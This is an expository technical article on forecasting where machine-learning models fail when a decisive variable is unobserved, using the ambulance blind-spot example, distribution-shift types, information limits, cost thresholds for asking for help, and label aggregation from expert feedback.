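# Predicting failures from proxy features when the causal feature is unobserved

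## How a missing variable makes a model fail

A machine-learning model computes its output, such as a diagnosis or a steering command, only from its inputs. If the inputs leave out a variable that determines whether the output is right, the model gives the same output in situations that need different ones, and in some of them it is wrong. Predicting failures from proxy features means forecasting those errors from features in the inputs that tend to occur together with the missing variable. Researchers studying reinforcement learning, causal inference, medical statistics and changing environments have each addressed part of the problem, mostly under different names.

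*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no ambulances or fire trucks. An agent (a program that chooses actions) trained in it never learns a feature for emergency vehicles. On a real road, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over for a nearby ambulance. The same street gives the agent identical inputs with or without an ambulance, and the agent has only one action for each distinct input, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. More practice in the simulator cannot change that. If the agent were retrained on real roads and learned to stop for ambulances while still unable to represent them, it would also stop on streets that have none.

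Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the presence of an ambulance correlates with features the agent does observe, such as the size or colour of a nearby vehicle, which may make its failures predictable. In this example, the presence of an emergency vehicle is the *hidden cause*, U, a variable that affects whether the model's output is right but is missing from its inputs. Vehicle size is a *proxy feature*, W, an observed feature that is statistically related to the hidden cause. The *proxy link*, P(W | U), is the distribution of the proxy given the hidden cause, here the distribution of sizes among emergency vehicles and among all other traffic. Streets with a large vehicle close behind may form a *failure region*, a set of observed inputs on which the model fails much more often than elsewhere. A *failure predictor* is a second model that estimates, from the observed features, the probability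 that the first one fails. An *oracle*, a person or system that can see the real situation, supplies the examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs needed to fit the failure predictor.

### The failure rate at a given input

Write x for everything the model observes, the proxy included, and F = 1 for a failure. The failure rate at x is then

P(F = 1 | x) = Σ_u P(F = 1 | x, u) · P(u | x)

where the sum runs over all values u of the hidden cause. The first factor is the mechanism: how often the output fails when the inputs are x and the hidden cause has the value u. For the driving agent it is close to one with an ambulance present and close to zero without. The second factor is the share of situations with inputs x in which the hidden cause has the value u, for instance how many of the streets that look like this one have an ambulance on them. The identity is just the law of total probability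 and assumes nothing about causes. Assumptions enter once somebody uses a failure rate from last year, or from another city, and so supposes that both factors have stayed put.

The proxy helps predict failures through the second factor, P(u | x). If the inputs carried no information about ambulances, P(u | x) would be the same at every x, and the hidden cause would not help a failure predictor tell one street from another.

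Bayes' rule opens the second factor up:

P(u | x) = P(x | u) · P(u) / P(x)

So the share of ambulances among streets that look like x depends on how ambulances look, P(x | u), and on how common they are, P(u). If either changes, the failure rate at x will change too, even if the mechanism stays the same.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that learns from the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, but not smoking, and is then used on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. Suppose, with invented figures, that its all-clear for obese patients is wrong for 5 percent of non-smokers and 20 percent of smokers, and that a fifth of obese people in the general population smoke. The failure rate for obese patients is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percent in the general population and 20 percent in the rehabilitation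 centre, where everyone belongs to the smoking group. The rate rises because the share of smokers is higher, although the model and the danger of smoking are unchanged. An auditor who could see only the inputs and errors would find the model failing two and a half times as often on apparently the same kind of patient.

The first factor can also change, for example when a new traffic rule alters which actions are acceptable near an ambulance, or when a retrained agent acts differently in the same state.

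### Absent, unused or random

A high failure rate at some input does not by itself point to a hidden cause. A decomposition of prediction error, long familiar in statistics, helps to sort out the possibilities. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, apply it to forecasts of how children's lives turn out. For an outcome Y, observed features X and a learned prediction f(X),

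E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among observationally identical people, meaning those with the same values on every feature. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error. No learning method can shrink it, because any model must give all of these people the same prediction. The second term, learning error, is the distance between the model's prediction and the group's true average. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), a working-paper version, shows in a table that the number of training cases affects only learning error, while the choice of features affects both terms.

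**The variable is absent.** This is the driving agent's problem, and it belongs to the first term. Lundberg and colleagues found the same problem in predictions about people when they interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey features. The best attempt reached an R² of 0.19 on new cases, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. One girl, Lola, had a grade average of 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning and her extended family had helped in other ways, but the survey measured none of this. A variable can also be partly absent because the survey measures it too coarsely. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option available.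 That put her in the same group as children whose home lives were probably far less violent, and her grades were well below the prediction.

The remedy is to measure more features. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) lists missing radar or lidar (laser ranging) in autonomous driving among its examples of omitted variables. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the effect with two classes of points that overlap along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. An extra feature reduces uncertainty on average, but it can rightly make an individual forecast less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a work on uncertainty in classification, a model may predict with near certainty that a property will not sell, then give odds closer to even once the inputs show that it is a Park Avenue penthouse.

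**The variable is in the input, but the model doesn't use it.** This error belongs to the second term. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with an artificial task, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each picture joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the classes apart. Every network that Shah and colleagues trained relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photograph did not change the result. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. If the digits stopped tracking the class, such a network would fail even though the photograph still identified the class.

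More data can help here, which it never can when the variable is absent. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a neural network as a compressor that picks the cheapest description of its training data. A candidate solution costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of N training examples because its predictions are imperfect, so the total is L + N·D. A simple shortcut has a low L, a more complex causal feature a low D. Setting the two totals against each other, the causal feature wins once

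N > (L_causal − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_causal)

In tests on coloured digits, where shape determined the label and colour only correlated with it, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data, as this theory predicts. But with still more data, a network may switch to complex cues specific to its training environments, which can fail in a new one.

Real robotaxis that obstruct ambulances probably belong under this heading more than under the first. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported one confirmed case in March. In July, a public call to action from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), titled *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, described a clear pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond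 to flashing lights, flares or smoke. The regulator's head wrote to the companies that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Cameras can register flashing lights and smoke, so the fault is more likely in how the software handles the signal. If so, better training and design could fix it without a new sensor.

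**The outcome is random even given all its causes.** Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reserve the word *aleatoric* for this inherent randomness, which no model could ever capture. Measuring more features cannot remove it. A failure predictor can still identify inputs where the failure rate is high, but there is no missing feature to find and add.

Randomness and a missing variable both contribute to the first term, and they are hard to tell apart because both lead identical inputs to different outcomes. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers can call an outcome unpredictable only relative to the information they have, and can never know that they have measured everything they could. Bella's case is borderline. Her grades collapsed after her father died, and he died after the survey had taken its last measurement of her childhood. His death was a cause, but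 for a forecast made when she was nine, it was effectively random. However, if an oracle with more information can predict which of several identical-looking cases will go wrong, then a variable is missing, and more information can repair the failure.

### Four ways the data can shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the data a failure predictor is fitted on and that of the data it is later applied to. Kinds of shift differ in what stays the same between the two distributions.

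- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs P(X) changes, while the distribution of outcomes at each input, P(Y | X), stays the same. The agent drives more at night, say, but each kind of street is as risky as it was.
- *Label shift*: the outcomes P(Y) change in frequency, while P(X | Y) stays the same. A disease spreads, and those who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- *Latent shift*: only the distribution of the hidden cause, P(U), changes, and every proxy link stays the same. A new hospital opens and ambulances become more frequent, with the usual sizes and colours.
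- *Link shift*: the proxy link P(W | U) itself changes. The ambulance service replaces its vans with ordinary cars.

Covariate shift changes the overall failure rate but not the failure rate at any given x. Latent shift is harder to recognise. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out that when the hidden cause U influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in P(U) alone can change P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all at once. P(X, Y | U) stays fixed, but the observed data do not show this because they do not include U. Covariate shift and label shift are special cases, as Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*. If U affects the outcome only through the inputs, U is irrelevant to the outcome once the inputs are known, and the result is covariate shift. If U affects the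 inputs only through the outcome, the result is label shift.

Link shift breaks the link between the proxy and the unobserved cause, which the other three shifts leave intact. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes shifts in terms of causal graphs, where a shift may remove some dependencies between variables and modify others. In the failure-rate identity, latent shift and link shift both act through P(u | x), so they can look alike at first. Suppose the agent's failures near large vehicles become rarer. There may be fewer ambulances (latent shift), in which case the agent fails less often overall. Or ambulances may have become smaller (link shift), in which case the failures have moved to streets with small vehicles, where the failure predictor gives no warning.

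### One bad case or a high failure rate

So far, a failure region has meant a region where failures are frequent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a *blind spot* more strictly, as an observed state for which the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations the state represents. One report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to establish a blind spot, but no number of safe reports can rule one out, because the action may be unacceptable in the next situation that produces the same inputs.

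Defining a blind spot as any state where the agent can fail appeals to safety engineers, and it works in a small world. In one of the games that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used for testing, the hidden hazard occurs only on the right half of the screen, so the left half has no blind spots. On open roads, an ambulance can turn up on practically any street, so practically every state of the driving agent is a blind spot. As failure records accumulate, the set of known blind spots can only grow. If the failure rate at an input is r and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n encounters is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent after 1,000 encounters and more than 99 percent after 5,000. A map that marks every state as dangerous can't help the agent decide when to ask for help.

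Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also use the word "blindspot" for a region with a high failure rate. They define it as a set of images that share a concept people can understand and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. The shared concept matters because anyone can assemble a set with a high failure rate by collecting errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people. A search method that returned only the misclassified 10 percent would wrongly suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a more recent method for finding groups of errors, addresses the related problem of groups that reflect noise rather than a systematic fault. It ranks groups higher when their members resemble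 one another and are misclassified in the same way.

A rate has the opposite weakness to a blind spot: it can make a rare disaster look negligible. How high a rate is too high depends on the stakes. If a failure costs c_F, a request for help costs c_H, and help always prevents the failure, then asking pays wherever

P(F = 1 | x) > c_H / c_F

When a failure is minor, such as mislabelling a zebra, the threshold is high and the region is small. As failures become more serious, the threshold approaches zero. In the limit, the region includes every input on which the model ever fails, which is the blind-spot definition.

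## How much of a failure region observed features can reveal

The rule for asking for help compares c_H / c_F with the failure rate P(F = 1 | x), which has to be estimated from past failures. More data and better learning methods bring the estimate closer to the true rate. But no method that uses only x can predict failures better than the true rate, and when the features in x are only weakly related to failure, even the true rate predicts it poorly.

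### The ceiling on failure prediction

Write q(x) for the true failure rate P(F = 1 | x), and g(x) for the output of any failure predictor. With F equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average squared error splits just as it did for the school grades:

E[(F − g(X))²] = E[q(X)(1 − q(X))] + E[(g(X) − q(X))²]

The first term does not contain g, so no learning method can change it. The second is zero when g equals q. The best failure predictor is therefore q. It is perfect only if q(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, which means the observed features determine whether the model fails.

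The same function gives the best ranking. If a person can check only a hundred states a day, checking those with the highest q(x) catches the most failures on average. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that may decline to answer, and its ideal ranking is the same. It compares real classifiers with a perfect ordering, in which a model that is right 98 percent of the time declines exactly the 2 percent it would get wrong. Engineers can reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from weak models, bad rankings and small samples, but not the part that comes from ambiguous inputs.

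Extra information can raise the limit on how much of a failure region a predictor can identify, but extra computation on the same information can't. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) ranks failure predictors by whether they have access to only the first model's prediction, its inputs as well, or some further representation of the case. A representation from inside the first model may be convenient for a small failure predictor, but it adds no information because the model computed it from the same inputs. A representation from outside can add information, as when a hospital that uses a bought-in X-ray model also has the patient's history and a doctor's observations.

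Gollakota and colleagues also prove that a second model can improve on the first model's estimate of its own error only where the first model is miscalibrated. This means that the first model's predicted probabilities do not match the observed frequencies in some group that the second model can identify. An example would be a driving agent that is confident but often errs near large vehicles.

For proxies there is a further limit. Suppose that the failure depends on the hidden cause alone, so that vehicle size adds nothing once somebody knows whether an ambulance is there. Then the proxy W, the hidden cause U and the failure F form a chain, and the data-processing inequality applies:

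I(W; F) ≤ I(W; U)

Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, usually measured in bits. Vehicle size carries information about failures only through its link to ambulances, so it can't carry more information about failures than about ambulances. This limit may not hold for a feature that is linked to failures in another way. For example, if the agent failed near ambulances only when driving fast, its speed would help to predict failures without carrying any information about ambulances.

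Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey sharper versions of the data-processing inequality in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. If a yes-or-no proxy has the wrong value with probability δ, whichever value the hidden cause has, the proxy keeps at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information that the cause carries about the failure. When δ = 0.1, this limit is 64 percent.

### The ambulance example in numbers

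The following figures are invented. Ambulances are present in 2 percent of states, and the agent fails in exactly those states. A large vehicle is visible in 90 percent of states with an ambulance and in 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 states:

| | Large vehicle | No large vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance: the agent fails | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No ambulance: the agent is right | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
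| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

A failure predictor that flags every large vehicle flags 1,160 of the 10,000 states (11.6 percent). It catches 180 of the 200 failures (90 percent), so 15.5 percent of its flags are correct. The other 20 failures are among the 8,840 unflagged states, a failure rate of 0.23 percent.

Most of the warnings are false, even though the proxy flags nine ambulances in ten, because states without an ambulance are 49 times as common as states with one and the proxy wrongly flags a tenth of them. The flag is still informative, since the failure rate is 2 percent overall, 15.5 percent among flagged states and about 0.2 percent among the rest. The uncertainty about ambulances is 0.141 bits, and vehicle size removes 0.049 bits of it, or about a third. That is well below the 64 percent limit, which has to hold for every possible frequency of ambulances.

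Observing another feature could improve on these figures, but a better algorithm could not, because vehicle size has only two values here and the table gives the true failure rate at each. Suppose the agent also observes colour, and a bright colour appears in 90 percent of states with an ambulance and 10 percent of states without one, the same rates as for size. Suppose also that colour and size are independent given whether an ambulance is present. Flagging only states with both signs would then flag 2.6 percent of states and catch 81 percent of the failures, and 62 percent of the flags would be correct. All these figures assume that ambulances stay as common as they were and look the same.

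Real tests can perform much like the ambulance flag. *BIMS-GA*, a search for markers of pancreatic cancer, reports a panel for which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 7.7 and a negative result multiplies them by 0.13, compared with 9 and 0.11 for the flag. If 5 percent of the people tested had the cancer, 29 percent of positive results and 99 percent of negative results would be correct. Like the flag, such a test is better at ruling out its target than at confirming it.

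### How costs set the threshold

The usefulness of a warning that is right 15.5 percent of the time depends on how much is lost by acting on it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the basic rule to Chow, who in 1970 proposed a classifier that declines to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act as if the less probable case were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

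The driving agent should ask for help when a large vehicle is visible if 15.5 percent exceeds c_H / c_F, meaning that a failure is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a request for help. It should also ask in the unflagged states only if a failure is more than 442 times as bad. Between those two ratios, it should ask only when a large vehicle is visible. Outside that range the flag doesn't affect its decision, because it should never ask below the lower ratio and always ask above the higher one.

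At a ratio of 50, using the flag greatly reduces the total penalty. If each request carries a penalty of 1 and each failure a penalty of 50, then over 10,000 states never asking gives a total of 200 × 50 = 10,000, and always asking also gives 10,000. Asking only at large vehicles gives 1,160 for the requests plus 20 × 50 = 1,000 for the failures it misses, a total of 2,160.

So far, help has always prevented the failure. If the helper errs with probability e, asking costs c_H + e·c_F on average, and it pays only where

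P(F = 1 | x) > c_H / c_F + e

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives an equivalent threshold for an AI agent that has finished its own work and can pass the task to a more capable agent. Before it has finished, the agent should hand over more readily, because completing the task itself would take more work. The helper's error rate sets a minimum for the threshold, however high the stakes. For example, a helper that is wrong 1 percent of the time is no use in the unflagged states, where the agent alone fails only 0.23 percent of the time.

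In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) analyze a case in which the person a robot asks for help may not have an answer either. After a failed attempt, their simulated robot can make a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask the person first. Each repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and each question carries a penalty of 3. The person gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, a useless one 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent. With these values, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59 percent chance of being right. That cutoff rises to 82 percent if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24 percent if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

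An agent may also be able to search for the answer itself. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once if the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60.

None of these rules requires an exact failure rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it is enough to know which side of the threshold the rate is on. At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is 2 percent, so the agent should ask near large vehicles if the failure rate there is 10 percent, and also if it is 20. A failure predictor with badly scaled probabilities can therefore still be useful if it ranks inputs correctly. When a method's scores are too extreme but their order is sound, Elkan recommends choosing the cutoff by trial on real cases. Rabanser and Papernot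 show that rescaling the scores does not fix a bad order, because it leaves the order unchanged.

### Hard cases for the correlation assumption

The approach of Ramakrishnan and colleagues depends on failures being correlated with observed features. Without some relation between them, a failure predictor could not generalise from the states an oracle has checked to new ones. But a correlation doesn't guarantee useful predictions, and features can predict failures in combination even if none of them correlates with failure on its own.

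**The correlation is too weak to act on.** Genetics has many examples. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) examines gene variants with a firmly established link to a disease. The strength of each link is given as an odds ratio, which is the odds of carrying the variant among patients divided by the odds among healthy people. To catch 80 percent of patients, a test based on a variant with an odds ratio of 1.5 would mislabel about 73 percent of healthy people. It would mislabel 29 percent with an odds ratio of 10 and 7 percent with an odds ratio of 50, but odds ratios that high are very rare in genetics. The invented ambulance flag has an odds ratio of 81, so that example assumes an unusually strong correlation.

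A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a feature is linked to an outcome, but it does not show how well the feature separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. Jakobsdottir and colleagues built a model from three genetic variants linked to age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Two of the variants had p-values around 10⁻¹³. In an age group where 1.5 percent of people have the disease, only 3 percent of those the model puts at high risk would have it.

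A flag with an odds ratio of 1.5 would help the driving agent only a little. If it marked 80 percent of the ambulances, the failure rate would be 2.2 percent in flagged states and 1.5 percent in the others. The flag would affect the agent's decisions only if a failure were between 46 and 68 times as bad as a request for help. For vehicle size, the range is 6.4 to 442 times.

**The hidden cause can be independent of each observed feature but not of a combination of them.** For example, a reversible lane carries inbound traffic in the morning and outbound traffic in the evening. An agent that uses the lane at all times, with no feature for the lane's current direction, fails whenever the lane is running the other way. It does observe the time of day and its own heading. If its trips are spread evenly across the combinations of time and heading, it fails on half of its morning trips, half of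 its evening trips, and half of its trips in each direction. Neither feature alone is correlated with failure, but the two together determine it completely.

The ceiling is unaffected, because P(F = 1 | x) is the failure rate given all the features at once, but the pattern is hard to find. Anyone who screens features one at a time will discard both. A decision tree has the same weakness because it splits the data on one feature at a time, and in Elkan's analysis of how trees choose their splits, a feature independent of the outcome gets the worst possible score. Checking combinations takes more data, since a thousand features form 499,500 pairs and some of them will match a short failure record by chance.

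Observed features cannot distinguish cases that differ only in the hidden cause. In Catcher, a game used by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit but should avoid the bad fruit that falls on the right half of the screen. It observes only the positions of the paddle and fruit. Position correlates with failure, but if half the fruit on the right is bad, a good and a bad fruit at the same spot look identical, and the best forecast for each is a 50 percent chance that it is bad. The agent can therefore learn to be more careful on the right, but it cannot learn which fruit to avoid there.

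Lundberg and colleagues interviewed the family of Charles, a pupil at an online school. For one term, he moved from the dining room to the basement and played video games there. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. Like the death of Bella's father, the move came after the survey's last childhood measurements, so no feature in the survey could distinguish him from similar children who had not moved. Lundberg and colleagues note that an unmeasured feature adds to the irreducible error to the extent that it is independent of the measured ones.

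Failures that are hard to tell apart with one sensor may be easy to tell apart with another. Pathak and Krishna made a simulated robot drop objects for a known reason: a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. They then trained classifiers to identify the reason. A classifier given an image taken before the robot touched the object did no better than chance. The best image-based classifier reached 55 percent, while a simple classifier given the forces at the wrist and gripper reached 99 percent. Pathak and Krishna say this gap is partly due to the simulator, whose images never show grip force, weight or friction.

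Their experiment also shows why a ceiling is hard to establish, since proving that information is absent would require ruling out every possible classifier. Pathak and Krishna therefore tried increasingly capable classifiers until the accuracy levelled off, and they call the result a plateau rather than a ceiling. A single successful classifier is enough to prove that the information is present, provided that it isn't exploiting an accident of the data. An image classifier for another kind of failure scored 99.8 percent, but fell to 60.5 percent from new camera angles because it had learned where a container sat in the picture.

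### Narrow failure regions blur first

When the hidden cause is a quantity, such as the slipperiness of a road, the shape of the failure region matters as well as the strength of the proxy. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, use a known result that makes this exact in one special case. Let the hidden cause U and the proxy W be jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them), with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Let f(u) be the failure rate when the hidden cause has the value u. Any such curve is a sum of standard components called Hermite polynomials:

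f(u) = a₀ + a₁H₁(u) + a₂H₂(u) + …, with H₁(u) = u, H₂(u) = u² − 1, H₃(u) = u³ − 3u

The order k of a component is its highest power, and higher orders have more bends. If the failure depends on U alone, the best forecast from the proxy is

P(F = 1 | W = w) = a₀ + a₁rH₁(w) + a₂r²H₂(w) + …

The component of order k keeps its shape, and its strength shrinks by the factor rᵏ. For example, the second-order component is U² − 1. Given W = w, the hidden cause U has mean rw and variance 1 − r², so the average of U² − 1 is r²w² + (1 − r²) − 1, which equals r²(w² − 1).

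With r = 0.5, little is left beyond the first few orders:

| Order k | Strength that survives, rᵏ | Variance that survives, r²ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

With r = 0.9, by comparison, a tenth-order component would keep 35 percent of its strength. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) gives a general bound. The part of the blurred curve above order d has a mean square at most r²ᵈ⁺² times that of the original curve. For r = 0.5 and d = 2 that is 1.6 percent, so a parabola in the proxy does almost as well as the best possible curve.

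Narrow and rapidly alternating failure regions need high orders to describe them, so they blur first. Compare two invented models that each fail in 8 percent of cases. One fails whenever the hidden cause is extreme, above 1.4 standard deviations. The other fails only in a narrow band around the average, within 0.1 standard deviations on either side. Seen through a proxy with r = 0.5, their failure rates are:

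| Proxy value w | Fails at high values of U | Fails in a narrow band of U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 32% | 4.7% |

The proxy separates safe inputs from dangerous ones for the model that fails at high values. But its forecast for the model that fails in the narrow band never rises much above the 8 percent average, even though knowing the hidden cause would let us predict every failure. The proxy is even less informative when the failure rate alternates. If the rate swung from 0 to 100 percent and back every two standard deviations of U, the forecast would stay between 48.8 and 51.2 percent.

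These numbers depend on the normal distribution, and the blurring differs under other distributions. Lin and colleagues also warn against concluding that noise makes relationships linear. If a failure rate has only a second-order component, a noisy proxy weakens that component but does not make it linear.

Their main argument is about models that move to a new setting. Suppose that a flexible model has learned a linear part, which holds everywhere, plus a curved part g_s. In the new setting the true curved part is g_t. If the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, using the learned curve changes the average squared error, compared with a purely linear model, by

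E[g_s(X)²] − 2E[g_s(X)g_t(X)]

If the curve keeps its shape but only 40 percent of its strength, the change is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 times E[g_s(X)²], so the linear model does better. The break-even point is 50 percent, or higher if limited data gives the flexible model a larger estimation error. That is a real risk for components the proxy has already blurred to a few percent of their strength.

The argument favours simple failure predictors only if the link between the proxy and the hidden cause varies between settings, mainly in its nonlinear part. If the link is stable, ignoring its curvature only reduces accuracy, and a linear model also goes wrong when the linear part changes. Lin and colleagues note that their result covers average squared error, and that rare but severe failures need a separate analysis.

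## Learning blind spots from an expert's feedback

In the ambulance example, a table gave the failure rate for every kind of state. Usually no such table exists, so someone has to learn where the agent fails from a limited number of situations that an oracle has judged, then generalize to the rest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a full procedure for this in 2018. They state its correlation assumption explicitly, writing that blind spots "do not occur at random".

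### How an expert's judgements become labels

The agent first learns a policy, π_sim, which picks an action for each state in the simulator. In the real world, each real state s_real looks to the agent like one simulated state s_sim, and many real states can look like the same one. The oracle can act well itself, and it can judge the agent through a function A(s, a), which is 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it isn't. A simulated state is a blind spot if

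A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that looks like s_sim

The agent has to learn a classifier C and a cutoff t from a limited number of the expert's judgements. C estimates the probability that a simulated state is a blind spot, and the agent asks for help when this probability is above t. The probability differs from the failure rate q(x), because a perfect classifier would give every blind spot a probability of 1, however rarely the agent fails there.

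The labels are noisy for two reasons. First, the agent cannot observe one of the relevant features. The oracle judges a real state, but the agent can only record the judgement under the simulated state, so the same simulated state may collect both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this *state representation noise*. Second, the oracle and the agent may disagree harmlessly, which creates *action mismatch noise*. If the oracle only demonstrates the task, the agent has to compare the oracle's actions with its own. A human driver may overtake a slow truck when the agent's choice to stay behind would also have been fine, and the agent would then record a false alarm.

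How much of this noise there is depends on how the oracle gives feedback:

- *Corrections*: the agent acts, and the oracle interrupts when an action is unacceptable. No interruption counts as approval.
- *Demonstrations*: the oracle acts, and every difference from the agent's choice counts as "unacceptable".
- *Reviewed demonstrations*: the oracle also goes back over the differences and says which of the agent's choices would have been acceptable.
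- *Random states*: the oracle gives feedback on states drawn at random, either by judging the agent's action or by showing its own.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would teach an agent by giving feedback at random states. They include this kind of feedback to measure how much worse the more natural kinds work.

### Combining labels that disagree

To decide which of the visited states are blind spots, the procedure uses an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of human observers. Here it estimates three numbers: the share of states that are blind spots, α; the rate of "unacceptable" labels at blind spots, ψ₁; and their rate at safe states, ψ₀. If m of a state's k labels are "unacceptable", the probability that the state is a blind spot is

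α ψ₁ᵐ (1 − ψ₁)ᵏ⁻ᵐ / [α ψ₁ᵐ (1 − ψ₁)ᵏ⁻ᵐ + (1 − α) ψ₀ᵐ (1 − ψ₀)ᵏ⁻ᵐ]

The algorithm starts with the average label in each state and estimates the three numbers from those averages. It then uses these numbers to recalculate each state's probability, and repeats until the results converge.

As a made-up example, suppose that a tenth of states are blind spots, and that the agent and the demonstrator disagree 30 percent of the time at blind spots and 2 percent of the time elsewhere. A state with two disagreements in five demonstrations then has a 90 percent chance of being a blind spot, but a majority vote would label it safe. In the Catcher game, majority voting labeled most states safe because "acceptable" labels were much more common. The Dawid-Skene algorithm did far better than majority voting when the data came from random states, but only about as well when the data came from demonstrations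 and the oracle was lenient.

When the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, safe states never receive an "unacceptable" label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix ψ₀ at zero. Each "acceptable" label then lowers the probability of a blind spot, and lowers it more if the agent fails often at blind spots. If the agent fails on half of its visits to a blind spot, five "acceptable" labels lower the probability from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. If it fails on 2 percent of visits, five labels lower it only to 9.1 percent, and a hundred lower it to 1.5 percent.

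The algorithm assumes one value of ψ₁ for all blind spots. This suits Catcher, where a bad fruit is equally likely everywhere on the right half of the screen. It would work less well in a city, because ambulances are common near hospitals and rare on most other streets. Using an average rate, the algorithm would conclude too soon that streets with few ambulances are not blind spots.

### Extending the labels to new states

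A random forest, a large set of decision trees whose votes are combined, then learns to predict the labels from the features the agent observes. States with more certain labels get more weight in training. Predicting labels from observed features is the step that depends on the correlation assumption.

Blind spots are often rare, and a forest trained on a few of them among many safe states might classify every state as safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore repeat the blind spots in the training data until both classes are equally large. This inflates the predicted probabilities of a blind spot, so they hold back 30 percent of the data and choose the cutoff t so that the share of held-back states with probabilities above t matches the share of blind spots estimated by the Dawid-Skene algorithm.

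A cutoff chosen this way ignores how serious a failure would be. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that their classifiers treat a mistake and an unnecessary question as equally important, and that a designer could choose another cutoff when mistakes are more serious. Any error in the estimated share of blind spots also carries over to the cutoff.

### What the feedback leaves out

The oracle in these experiments was a program that used a second agent's estimates of how good each action was. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained this agent on the "real" version of each game. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes.

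The table shows how well the classifier identified blind spots in Catcher among states it had no labels for. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
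| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

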